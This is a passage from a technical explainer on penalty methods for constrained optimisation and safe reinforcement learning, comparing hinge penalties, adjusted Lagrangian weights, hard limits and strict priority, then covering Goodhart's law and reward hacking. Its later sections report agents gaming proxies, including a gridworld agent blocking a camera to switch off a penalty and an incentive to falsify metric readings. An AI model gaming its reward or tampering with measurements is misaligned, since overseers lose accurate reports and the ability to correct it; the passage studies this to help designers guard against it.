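If the weight is below the shadow price, the agent will worsen the secondary objective as long as each further unit of worsening gains more than the weight. In the quadratic example, a hinge of weight 3 lets x rise to 1.5, where further worsening gains exactly 3 per unit. The designer sets the exchange rate by choosing the weight, but the amount of worsening at that rate depends on the task.

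So the trade survives because it is efficient, and it can be large. The weight of 4 minutes per unit that allowed the delivery robot's plan P, which used an extra half unit of fuel, would also allow a plan that used 30 extra units if each one saved 20 minutes.

With a squared hinge, a small trade remains worthwhile at any finite weight. In the quadratic example with a weight of 99, moving from 1 to 1.02 lowers the primary cost by about 0.08 and adds a penalty of about 0.04. For large weights, the remaining excess is roughly the shadow price divided by twice the weight, so doubling the scale of the primary cost roughly doubles the excess, from 0.02 to 0.04. The designer therefore needs some idea of the shadow price to choose a weight that keeps violations small.

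The designer can also allow the trade explicitly by setting a tolerance in the metric's own units. A tolerance of 0.2 moves the start of the penalty to 1.2, where the shadow price is 3.6, so any hinge weight of 3.6 or more gives exactly x = 1.2. The agent uses the whole tolerance because no penalty applies within it. Rescaling the primary cost leaves the result at 1.2 as long as the weight stays above the new threshold.

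If the designer knows how much worsening is acceptable, a tolerance with a comfortably large weight is the more predictable choice. If the designer instead knows what a unit of worsening is worth, the hinge should have no tolerance and a weight equal to that value. A weight below the shadow price is then acceptable, because the designer wants the agent to make every trade whose benefit outweighs the worsening.

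### The theorem in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the theorem to training policies. Each update of their algorithm, P3O, optimises the new policy's expected reward with a hinge penalty on any amount by which its expected cost would exceed the limit. Under their Theorem 1, the penalised update has the same solutions as the update with hard limits once the weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier can change from one update to the next, and its value is unknown.

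In the quadratic example, a hinge weight of 1,000 does no more harm than a weight of 4. In training, an excessive weight does have a cost. P3O estimates how a new policy would perform from states that the old policy visited. Theorem 2 in the same paper bounds the resulting error in the worst case by a quantity proportional to

> weight × number of limits × √(difference between the old and new policies)

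Doubling the weight doubles this bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the size of each update and offer two ways of choosing the weight. The first raises it step by step up to a cap. The second rescales the estimated gains and costs to a standard range, so that doubling the primary reward no longer doubles the shadow price and a single fixed weight works reasonably well across tasks.

On two of the simulated tasks, the trained agents finished with average costs close to the limit: 46 against a limit of 50, and 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. The hinge gives an agent no reason to leave a safety margin, so ordinary variation in training can push the average slightly over the limit. To create a margin, the designer can set the reference level inside the true limit, as with a squared hinge.

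A test on simulated driving the same year suggests that a wide range of weights can work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, trained a car to drive fast, with a cost for each step above a speed limit. If the weight was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, but the learning curves were almost identical for all weights that were large enough. They recommend a weight above 5, though that number depends on the scale of their rewards. With a weight of 5, the car still broke the limit in about 5 steps of each 500-step episode, compared with nearly every step without the penalty.

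The weight can also matter above the threshold because a hinge on single episodes penalises chance variation, as it did with the delivery robot's fuel use. Suppose that in the quadratic example each episode's reading is either x + 0.5 or x − 0.5, with equal probability, and the hinge applies to each reading separately. A weight of 4 now gives x = 1.5, a weight of 8 gives x = 1, and any weight from 10 upwards gives x = 0.5. Applying the hinge to the average reading restores the threshold of 4. This may partly explain why *CSPO* describes penalty methods as prone to overly cautious policies at one setting and persistent violations at another, even though the solution should be the same at every sufficient weight according to the theorem.

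*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses hinges to train an agent from a fixed set of recorded experience. The limits are consistency conditions on the agent's estimates of future reward, not secondary metrics in the usual sense. When the estimates are stored in a table, the problem is a linear program, which is convex, and the hinges are exact above a finite weight. The proof does not extend to the neural networks that the paper uses in its larger experiments.

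Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, instead use a squared hinge to train agents to explore as widely as possible within a limit. Because the squared hinge is smooth, they can prove that training converges, but they guarantee only that any violation will be no larger than a chosen small number, as the quadratic example would suggest. For problems that are not smooth anyway, they find the plain hinge easier to analyse. The kink in the plain hinge has long been controversial among optimisation researchers because, as Burke notes, it can prevent an algorithm from converging quickly near the solution.

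### When the cheapest violation is the largest

In the quadratic example, violations bring diminishing returns, so no unit of worsening can gain more than the shadow price at the limit. If returns increase, the shadow price underestimates the weight needed. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses a problem of this kind to argue against weighted sums. The agent chooses x between 0 and π/2, its primary cost is cos x, and the secondary metric is sin x. With a limit of 0.5 on sin x, the best choice is x = π/6, where the primary cost is √3/2, or about 0.87. The shadow price is 0.5/0.87, or about 0.58.

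No weighted sum finds this solution. The function cos x + c sin x curves downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The agent therefore goes to π/2, where sin x is 1, if the weight is below 1. If the weight is above 1, it goes to 0 and gives up all its gains on the primary objective. The two ends tie when the weight is exactly 1. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that designers should state firm requirements as constraints, but they exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only when a requirement is violated.

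A hinge does find the solution, if the weight is large enough. Up to π/6 there is no penalty and the primary cost falls steadily, so the best choice in that range is π/6 itself. From π/6 to π/2 the total is

> cos x + w(sin x − 0.5)

which also curves downwards, so only the two ends of this range can be best. At π/6 the total is √3/2. At π/2 it is w/2, because the primary cost is 0 and the excess is 0.5. The limit therefore holds only if w/2 is at least √3/2, which means a weight of at least √3, or about 1.73. This is three times the shadow price.

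When the weight is below √3, the best solution is x = π/2, the largest violation available. With this penalty, no weight makes the agent choose a value of sin x only slightly above 0.5. With a squared hinge, the best solution also jumps, at a weight of about 3.3, and just above that weight sin x is about 0.62.

The first small worsening gains only 0.58 per unit, but the full worsening, an excess of 0.5, gains 0.87, or 1.73 per unit. Similarly, a delivery robot might be able to save time by taking a motorway but have to burn a lot of fuel to reach it. Going part of the way would save no time, so the shadow price at the present fuel level would not reflect the time the motorway could save.

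More generally, a hinge blocks every violation if its weight is at least the largest gain per unit of excess from any available policy. In a convex problem, this rate is the shadow price. In the delivery example, it was 20 minutes per unit, from plan P. To calculate it, a designer would generally have to know every policy the agent might find.

The cosine example also contradicts Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues as stated, which implies that a weight of 0.58 is enough. Their proof assumes that the constrained solution minimises the primary cost plus the multiplier times the amount over the limit. This is true in convex problems, but in the cosine problem that sum is highest at the constrained solution, π/6. Neural network policies generally make the problem non-convex, so the largest multiplier is best treated as a lower bound on the weight.

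A tolerance can raise the necessary weight. In the cosine example, a tolerance of 0.1 moves the limit to 0.6 and raises the weight from 1.73 to 2, whereas in the quadratic example a tolerance of 0.2 lowered it from 4 to 3.6. The tolerance in the cosine example removes part of the penalty for the full violation, but the agent gains little from the extra room, so the jump to π/2 becomes relatively more attractive.

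If the limit applies to an average over episodes, an agent that can randomise avoids this difficulty. Mixing two policies mixes their average costs in the same proportions, so the agent can reach any point on the straight line between the ends of the curve. Wolf and colleagues rely on a hidden convexity of this kind. In the cosine example, an agent that plays x = 0 in half its episodes and x = π/2 in the other half averages 0.5 on both the primary cost and the secondary metric. This meets the limit at a much lower primary cost than the 0.87 available at π/6. A hinge on the average is then exact from a weight of 1, but the resulting policy has the worst possible violation in half its episodes.

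Training may also hide the problem for a while. At any weight between 0.58 and 1.73, the best solution lies at π/2, but a small step beyond π/6 raises the total. At a weight of 1, for instance, the total climbs from 0.87 to 0.91 before it falls to 0.5. A training method that moves in small steps may stay at the limit, so the penalty will appear to work. With more exploration or a stronger optimiser, the agent could get past that rise and reach the full violation at the same weight. A better test of the weight is to search for policies with large violations and check how much each one gains per unit of excess.

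## Alternatives: adjusted weights, hard limits and strict priority

Designers often know what limit a secondary metric should meet without knowing what weight would enforce it. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues note in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) that for a walking robot, it is easier to specify a minimum speed or maximum energy use than to tune a weight by hand. Several methods therefore start from the limit and either work out the weight during training or use no weight.

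### The Lagrangian update

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The task is then to

> maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit, for every cost

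The Lagrangian method handles the limits with a weighted sum whose weights change during training. With a primary cost and one secondary metric, the agent minimises

> primary cost + weight × (metric − limit)

and after each round of training the algorithm resets the weight:

> new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (metric − limit))

The weight rises while the metric is over the limit and falls while it is under. The maximum keeps the weight from going negative, since a negative weight would reward making the metric worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the weight as a learned penalty for violating the limit. The first formula has no hinge, so a metric under the limit lowers the total, as in any weighted sum.

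In the quadratic example, where the limit on x is 1, the agent's best choice at a weight of w is x = 3 − w/2. The table shows the update for three step sizes, starting from a weight of 0.

| Round | Weight (step 1) | x (step 1) | Weight (step 3) | x (step 3) | Weight (step 4) | x (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
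| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 0 | 3 |

x starts 2 over the limit, so with a step size of 1, the weight rises by 2. That brings x down to 2, which is 1 over the limit, so the weight rises by 1, and so on. The weight approaches the shadow price of 4 and x approaches the limit of 1, without the designer having to know the shadow price in advance.

Each round multiplies the weight's distance from 4 by (1 − step size/2). With a step size of 3, the weight therefore overshoots 4 before settling there, and with a step size of 4, it jumps between 0 and 8 forever.

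### Why the weight may oscillate

The table assumes the agent finds its best x at every weight. In real training the policy changes only a little between updates, so the weight can keep rising after the policy starts to correct itself. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The weight is a running sum of past violations, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The high weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, and it comes down again only while the agent is more cautious than the limit requires.

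Slower weight updates reduce the overshoot, but the agent may then break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues instead add one term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The weight can then start to fall while the violation is shrinking.

Smaller steps do not always fix the problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example that in its simplest form has one player choosing x to maximise xy while another chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players follow the slope with a step size of 0.1, they circle the solution and move about 0.5% further from it with each update. A smaller step only slows the drift. The usual guarantees for such methods cover the average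 of all the policies produced in training, but a developer deploys the last one. Li and colleagues address this by predicting the next update of both the policy and the weight and correcting for it in advance.

Oscillation remains an active research problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a recognised difficulty even with a single weight, and a worse one when a neural network sets a separate weight for each state. Such a network can generalise too broadly and penalise safe states near dangerous ones.

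If the agent is slow to learn the required behaviour, the weight keeps growing until the policy updates are large enough to destabilise training. To prevent this, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, rescale all the weights, including the one on the primary objective, so that they sum to 1.

### What a limit on the average allows

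Suppose the delivery company sets a limit of 51 units of fuel and trains its robot with an adjusted weight. The weight climbs to about 1.33 minutes per unit, where plans P and Q have equal totals. The robot chooses Q when the weight is just below that value, and because Q is 7 units over the limit, the weight goes up. It chooses P when the weight is just above that value, and because P is only half a unit under the limit, the weight comes down one-fourteenth as fast. The robot ends up using Q in one round out of 15. It averages exactly 51 units and 89.3 minutes, so it satisfies the limit even though it burns 58 units whenever it uses Q.

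This mixture is the best solution to the constrained problem as stated, because the limit applies only to the expected total. Better training would not remove it. Roy and colleagues note that constrained decision processes can require randomised policies, whereas ordinary ones can always be solved with a deterministic policy.

The bad episodes can depend on where the agent starts. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on average safety cost. The agents learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some episodes were about as unsafe as those of an agent trained with no limit. In the paper's tests, damping the weight as Stooke and colleagues do made training steadier but left the final results similar, because the limit still applied to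 the average.

### Hard limits

A hard limit removes the options that violate it. If the limit is 51 units in every round, the robot can choose among the present plan, P and R, of which P is the fastest. Q is unavailable however much time it saves. The designer doesn't need to set a weight or estimate the shadow price.

One way to enforce a hard limit is projection, which moves the policy after each training step to the nearest one that satisfies the limit. In the quadratic example, a step might take x from 1 to 1.4, and projection would return it to 1. Another way is to restrict which actions the system can choose. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that an AI system first discard any action that breaks an active constraint, such as one on privacy or consent, and weigh preferences such as helpfulness and style only among the remaining actions. An irreversible action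 would then not become acceptable merely because it was likely to complete the user's task.

Both methods require knowing, before the agent acts, which options would break the limit. The delivery robot would need a reliable forecast of its fuel use. For language models, Peng and colleagues consider projection impractical because the algorithm would have to search an enormous space of possible answers using a harm score that has no explicit formula.

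Sootla and colleagues use a different method to enforce a limit in every episode. Their agent observes how much of its safety budget remains, and once the budget runs out, a fixed high cost (infinite in theory) replaces the normal cost at every later step. In the double-pendulum task, raising this cost from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the limit.

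### Strict priority

Lexicographic ordering ranks objectives by priority and uses a lower objective only to break ties in a higher one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second. Under this definition, no gain in the second reward can compensate for a loss in the first.

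If fuel ranks above time, the robot rejects plan P, which uses half a unit more fuel than the present plan to save ten minutes. It also abandons the present plan for R, because it will accept any delay to save any fuel. Strict priority therefore rewards needless fuel savings even more strongly than the weighted sum does. The designer can avoid this by giving priority only to reducing fuel use above 50 units. The present plan and R then both have zero excess, so the robot keeps the present plan because it is faster.

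| Rule | Plan chosen | Minutes | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fuel at most 51 | P in 14 rounds of 15, Q in one | 89.3 | 51 |
| Fuel at most 51 in every round | P | 90 | 50.5 |
| Least fuel, then least time | R | 103 | 45 |
| Fuel within 5.5 of the least possible, then least time | P | 90 | 50.5 |
| Least fuel above 50, then least time | Present | 100 | 50 |

Skalse and colleagues' algorithms include a small tolerance. Without one, noise in the agent's estimates would break almost every tie and the second objective would hardly ever count. They measure the tolerance from the best attainable value, not from present performance, so admitting P would require a tolerance of 5.5 units. Measuring from the best attainable value can help when the designer wants as much safety as possible but does not know how much the environment allows, because a fixed limit might be too loose or impossible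 to meet.

Strict priority suits cases where no gain on the lower objective, however large, justifies a loss on the higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies it to shutdown, ranking an instruction to stop above the system's current task. *SPA* (2025) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness when training language models.

Strict priority can produce an agent that does nothing useful. On a grid with unsafe squares, one of Skalse and colleagues' agents was the safest of those tested but earned none of the reward for reaching the goal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that agents trained with earlier lexicographic methods could also fail to reach their goals, and proposes fixes that help in many cases.

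### The case for constraints

Besides the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues argue for using constraints when a requirement is firm because a weight does not specify the level the designer wants. The designer therefore has to train a model, measure the metric, change the weight and train again.

They demonstrated this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, requiring that at most half of its connections stay active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried a weight between those of the two nearest results and reached 50.5% on the seventh training run, within their margin of one percentage point. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one run. The search took extra computing time but did not make the models worse, since training accuracy was above 99.9% in all seven runs.

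In a second test, a simple classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for an adjusted weight. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%, with 84% accuracy, but none of the fixed weights did. A fixed weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% but cut accuracy to 74%. The adjusted weight settled at 1.83, so a fixed weight close to that might have worked, and they accept that a finer search could find one. But the range of usable fixed weights is narrow, whereas every step size tested from about 0.002 to 100 worked.

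The search for suitable weights becomes much harder with several metrics. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and performed well. When they added a third requirement, about energy, none of the 343 combinations did. Their penalties counted every lapse, including those within the permitted 10% or 1%, so the experiment tested weighted sums, not conditional penalties.

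Good weights may not transfer even between two versions of the same task. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reimplementation of an experiment in which a simulated robot runs with limited motor torque. In the original, the robot earned almost no reward at a weight of 0.1, whereas in the reimplementation it still earned about 1,500 at a weight of 1.

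Ramirez and colleagues' last objection is that adjusting weights weakens accountability, because lowering a weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning. A language model that should never give unsafe answers might give a few for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. A change to a written limit is visible, and anyone can check the trained model against the limit.

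### Whether the objections apply to a hinge

Ramirez and colleagues direct these objections at weighted sums. They exempt penalties on violations, and that exemption covers a hinge penalty with a fixed weight, although classical penalty methods often raise the weight until the violation is small enough.

With a hinge, the complaint that a weight does not state the desired level mostly no longer applies, because the hinge includes the reference level and a large enough weight holds the metric there. In the 70% test, a hinge on the shortfall would probably have worked at all six fixed weights that overshot, since they were all above 1.83. This assumes that the problem behaves like a convex one, and Ramirez and colleagues did not test a hinge.

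The designer still has to tune the weight, but this is easier. They can keep doubling it until the violation disappears, although each attempt may take a full training run.

The designer can also combine the two methods by adjusting the weight of a hinge during training. In the quadratic example with a step size of 3, the weight jumps from 0 to 6, which is more than needed, but the hinge still holds x at exactly 1, so the weight stays at 6 and nothing oscillates. Peng and colleagues use a rule of this kind for language models. Their average of hinges is never negative, so the weight can only rise, and they cap it. The drawback is that a high weight caused by early mistakes or noise never comes down.

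The accountability objection still applies. If a designer lowers the hinge weight in the quadratic example from 4 to 3, x rises to 1.5, but the reference level in the formula stays at 1. A reader could easily mistake 1 for the level the system achieves. A tolerance would show how much worsening is permitted, and the designer should report the measured level in any case.

### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

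Ramirez and colleagues accept that a constraint is unsuitable for a soft preference. If using 51 units of fuel is only slightly worse than using 50, a rule that accepts 51 but rejects 51.01, however large the saving, makes a sharper distinction than the company's interests justify. A hinge penalty weighted at the real cost of fuel avoids this.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. For example, Bohez and colleagues describe a pendulum that cannot earn the required reward while it is still swinging up. If the delivery company set a limit of 40 units, a hard limit would leave the robot with no plan. An adjusted weight would keep rising until the robot accepted any delay to save a little fuel, though Ramirez and colleagues point out that this endless growth is at least a useful warning. With a fixed hinge and a weight of 4, the robot would choose R and would still reject a plan that took 200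 minutes to save one more unit.

Fixed penalties are also simpler to train with, because the objective stays the same. The extra computation for an adjusted weight is small, about 5% and 2% in Ramirez and colleagues' two timing tests, but the designer may have to tune the damping as well as the step size. An adjusted weight can also react late, because it may have fallen close to zero during a long safe period and needs time to recover when the policy crosses the limit again. The fixed hinge in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies its full weight as soon as the model breaks the limit.

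## Goodhart's law and the quantities no penalty covers

The calculations so far assume that the designer has listed everything that matters and can measure it accurately. If the list is incomplete, optimisation may use up a quantity missing from it. If a measurement is faulty, a penalty on it may hold the reading steady while the real quantity gets worse.

### What happens to an attribute nobody lists

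*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about. Each attribute has a minimum value, and higher values are better. Resources are limited, so giving up a little of one attribute always frees resources for the others. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

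Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the optimisation would not have settled yet.

Suppose a delivery service has scores for speed, fuel economy and care with parcels. The three scores can add up to at most 48, and none can fall below 1. The company's true value is the sum of the scores' base-2 logarithms, so doubling any score adds one point and halving it subtracts one. The service starts with 16 on each.

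| What the robot optimises | Speed | Fuel economy | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (present service) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Speed | 46 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Speed, with a hinge on economy below 16 | 31 | 16 | 1 | 9.0 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 4 | 35 | 12 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Speed, with hinges on economy and care below 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

Giving up one unit of economy adds one unit of speed, so any hinge weight above 1 keeps economy at its reference level. A weighted sum with a weight above 1 on economy would maximise economy and leave speed at 1.

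The theorem does not directly cover a hinge penalty, because it requires a proxy that always rises with each attribute it mentions, and a hinge is flat on the good side of its reference. But the same argument applies wherever the hinge is flat, so the robot gives up any surplus economy and uses the whole tolerance of 4. If economy had started at 20 with a reference of 16, it would have dropped to 16.

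If the robot optimises fully, care falls to 1 with or without the hinge on economy. If it stops earlier, the hinge can make care fall further than it otherwise would. Suppose the company only needs a speed of 28, and the robot takes the extra 12 units equally from whatever is unprotected. Without a hinge, economy and care both fall to 10, and the service is worth about 11.5. With a hinge on economy, all 12 units come from care, which falls to 4, and the service is worth only 10.8 even though economy is protected.

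Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the minimum isn't necessarily harmful, since the person may care little about the attribute or its minimum may be acceptable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, then optimising the proxy eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level. Diminishing returns are a typical cause. In the example, lowering the minimum for care from 1 to 0.001 would reduce the value by about another 10 points.

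These results depend on the attributes competing. If scratching the paint on a gate saves a delivery robot no time, the robot has no incentive to scratch it or to avoid scratching it. Attributes are most at risk when sacrificing them helps the primary objective.

Omitted quantities are also likely to be hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely difficult to measure. In their simulation, the proxy could include any two of the four, and for every pair the true value eventually fell below its starting level. Penalties also tend to omit quantities that are hard to measure, because a hinge penalty is computed from a number.

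One remedy in the paper is to hold all unmentioned attributes at their starting levels, so that every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Putting a hinge on every attribute comes close to this, but in the delivery example all 48 units are already in use, so the robot can't improve on the present speed unless it finds some waste. The paper also notes that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Its other remedy is to revise the proxy during optimisation, which can work if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. For a designer using hinges, this suggests monitoring many more metrics than the reward penalises, and adding a hinge when one of them starts to get worse.

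### When the secondary metric is itself a proxy

A fuel gauge or a harm score stands in for what the designer wants to protect, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. Its basic model accepts every state whose measured value passes a threshold, which is close to how a heavily weighted hinge penalty treats candidate policies.

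Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement noise. If a measurement is the true value plus a random error, selecting for good measurements also selects for lucky errors. Suppose 100 candidate policies all truly exceed a fuel limit by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the errors are normally distributed, and the designer measures each policy once. About 16 will appear to meet the limit, because about 16% of normal errors are more than one standard deviation too low. Their measurements will average about half a standard deviation inside the limit, so many won't look like borderline cases.

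A hinge with a large weight ranks these 16 above the other 84, although all 100 burn the same amount of fuel. If burning more fuel saves time, the 16 also beat policies that actually meet the limit. As the search widens, larger violations can appear compliant. With 100 candidates that exceed the limit by two standard deviations, the chance that at least one appears compliant is about 90%. At three standard deviations the chance is 13%, but with 10,000 candidates more than a dozen would be expected to appear compliant.

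If the designer measures the 16 policies again, only two or three should pass. Averaging nine independent readings per policy cuts the error to a third, so the original violation becomes three standard deviations and the expected number passing falls from 16 to about 0.1. Setting the reference level stricter than the true limit also lets fewer violating policies pass, but it somewhat reduces performance on the primary objective.

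Once a policy is on the flat part of the hinge, a lower reading does not improve its score. All 16 policies therefore receive a penalty of zero. A weighted sum would favour the policy with the luckiest reading, typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, and might accept a slower plan to get it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If large errors are common enough to follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal itself, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the best-scoring candidates. For example, a fuel gauge might usually be accurate but sometimes read zero. Under the weighted sum with a weight of 4, a false reading of 0 instead of 50 improves the score as much as saving 200 minutes. Under the hinge, the false reading brings no extra benefit, but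 a policy that burns 100 units while the gauge falsely reads zero still passes.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds they were built for. Suppose a hinge penalty applies when a crane operates in winds above 20 metres per second, but the instrument never reads above 18. The penalty would seem to work in ordinary weather, but it would stay at zero in every storm.

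A hinge does not reward the optimiser for pushing the secondary metric to a good extreme, but the primary objective can still push it to a bad one, where the measurement may be untested. The designer should therefore test the measurement well past the reference level on the bad side, where the penalty has to work.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. If a designer tried to protect informativeness with a hinge penalty on answers below 200 words, the model could pad its short answers to 200 words without making them more informative. Unlike a reward for every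 word, the hinge would give it no reason to pad them further.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the problem, such as the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Under a hinge penalty, an agent can gain up to the weight times the excess by falsifying the reading. The delivery robot's plan Q burns 8 units over the reference, so hiding the excess avoids a penalty of 32 minutes at a weight of 4 and 160 minutes at a weight of 20. Raising the weight, the usual response to persistent violations, therefore also increases the incentive to tamper.

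*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak for adversarial strategies, but says this could change. Simple tampering doesn't require a powerful model if the environment makes it easy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirms earlier results from a small gridworld where blocking a camera switches off a penalty. The rate of reward hacking was 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and zero under MONA, which shortens the agent's planning horizon and rewards it for actions that a far-sighted overseer approves.

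### Is a conditional reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether optimising a proxy could go wrong. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies A and B such that

> expected proxy reward of A < expected proxy reward of B, and expected true reward of A > expected true reward of B

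Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, and ties don't count as reversals. A hinge treats all levels on the good side of the reference as tied, so it might seem a safe simplification of a more detailed objective.

Suppose three delivery routes take the same time and use 40, 50 and 52 units of fuel. Every unit matters to the company, so it prefers 40 to 50 and 50 to 52. The robot's hinge penalty applies only above 50 units, so 40 and 50 get the same penalty and 52 ranks last. The hinge never reverses the company's preference between two routes, so it is unhackable on these three policies.

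This changes if the robot can randomise. A mixed policy that uses the 40-unit route half the time and the 52-unit route otherwise averages 46 units, which is better for the company than a steady policy that always uses 50. But a hinge applied to each round gives the mixed policy an average excess of 1 and the steady policy an excess of 0. The steady policy therefore ranks first under the penalty, and the rewards are hackable.

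Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This remains true when the set is limited to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy. For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist.

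The theorem covers rewards that add up step by step. A hinge on average fuel use does not add up this way, and in the route example it avoids the reversal. The steady and mixed policies both get a penalty of zero, and a policy with lower average fuel use never gets a larger penalty than one with higher use. But reversals return once journey times differ. A company that would give up 4 minutes to save any unit of fuel prefers plan R to the present plan, but the conditional penalty ranks the present plan higher.

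Most practical conditional rewards are hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. The definition doesn't distinguish missed improvements, such as ranking R below the present plan, from plans that score well and do serious damage. It also doesn't account for how likely training is to result in either.

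### When the true objective is unknown

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a less demanding standard in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as an existing system or typical human behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method for correcting a proxy with feedback produces a reward that is not hackable in this sense.

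Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator that rewards average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But when the researchers optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. A hinge penalty on ramp waiting times could have prevented this if somebody had thought to include it. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing the constraints and weights.

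Their alternative is to penalise departures from the base policy's behaviour:

> proxy reward − λ × √χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy distributes its time across situations and actions. To calculate it, one takes how many times more common each situation is under the new policy than under the base policy, averages this ratio over the new policy's experience, and subtracts 1. The weight λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, the method has the guarantee

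> true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² rises to 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The guarantee applies only if the new policy never enters situations that don't occur under the base policy.

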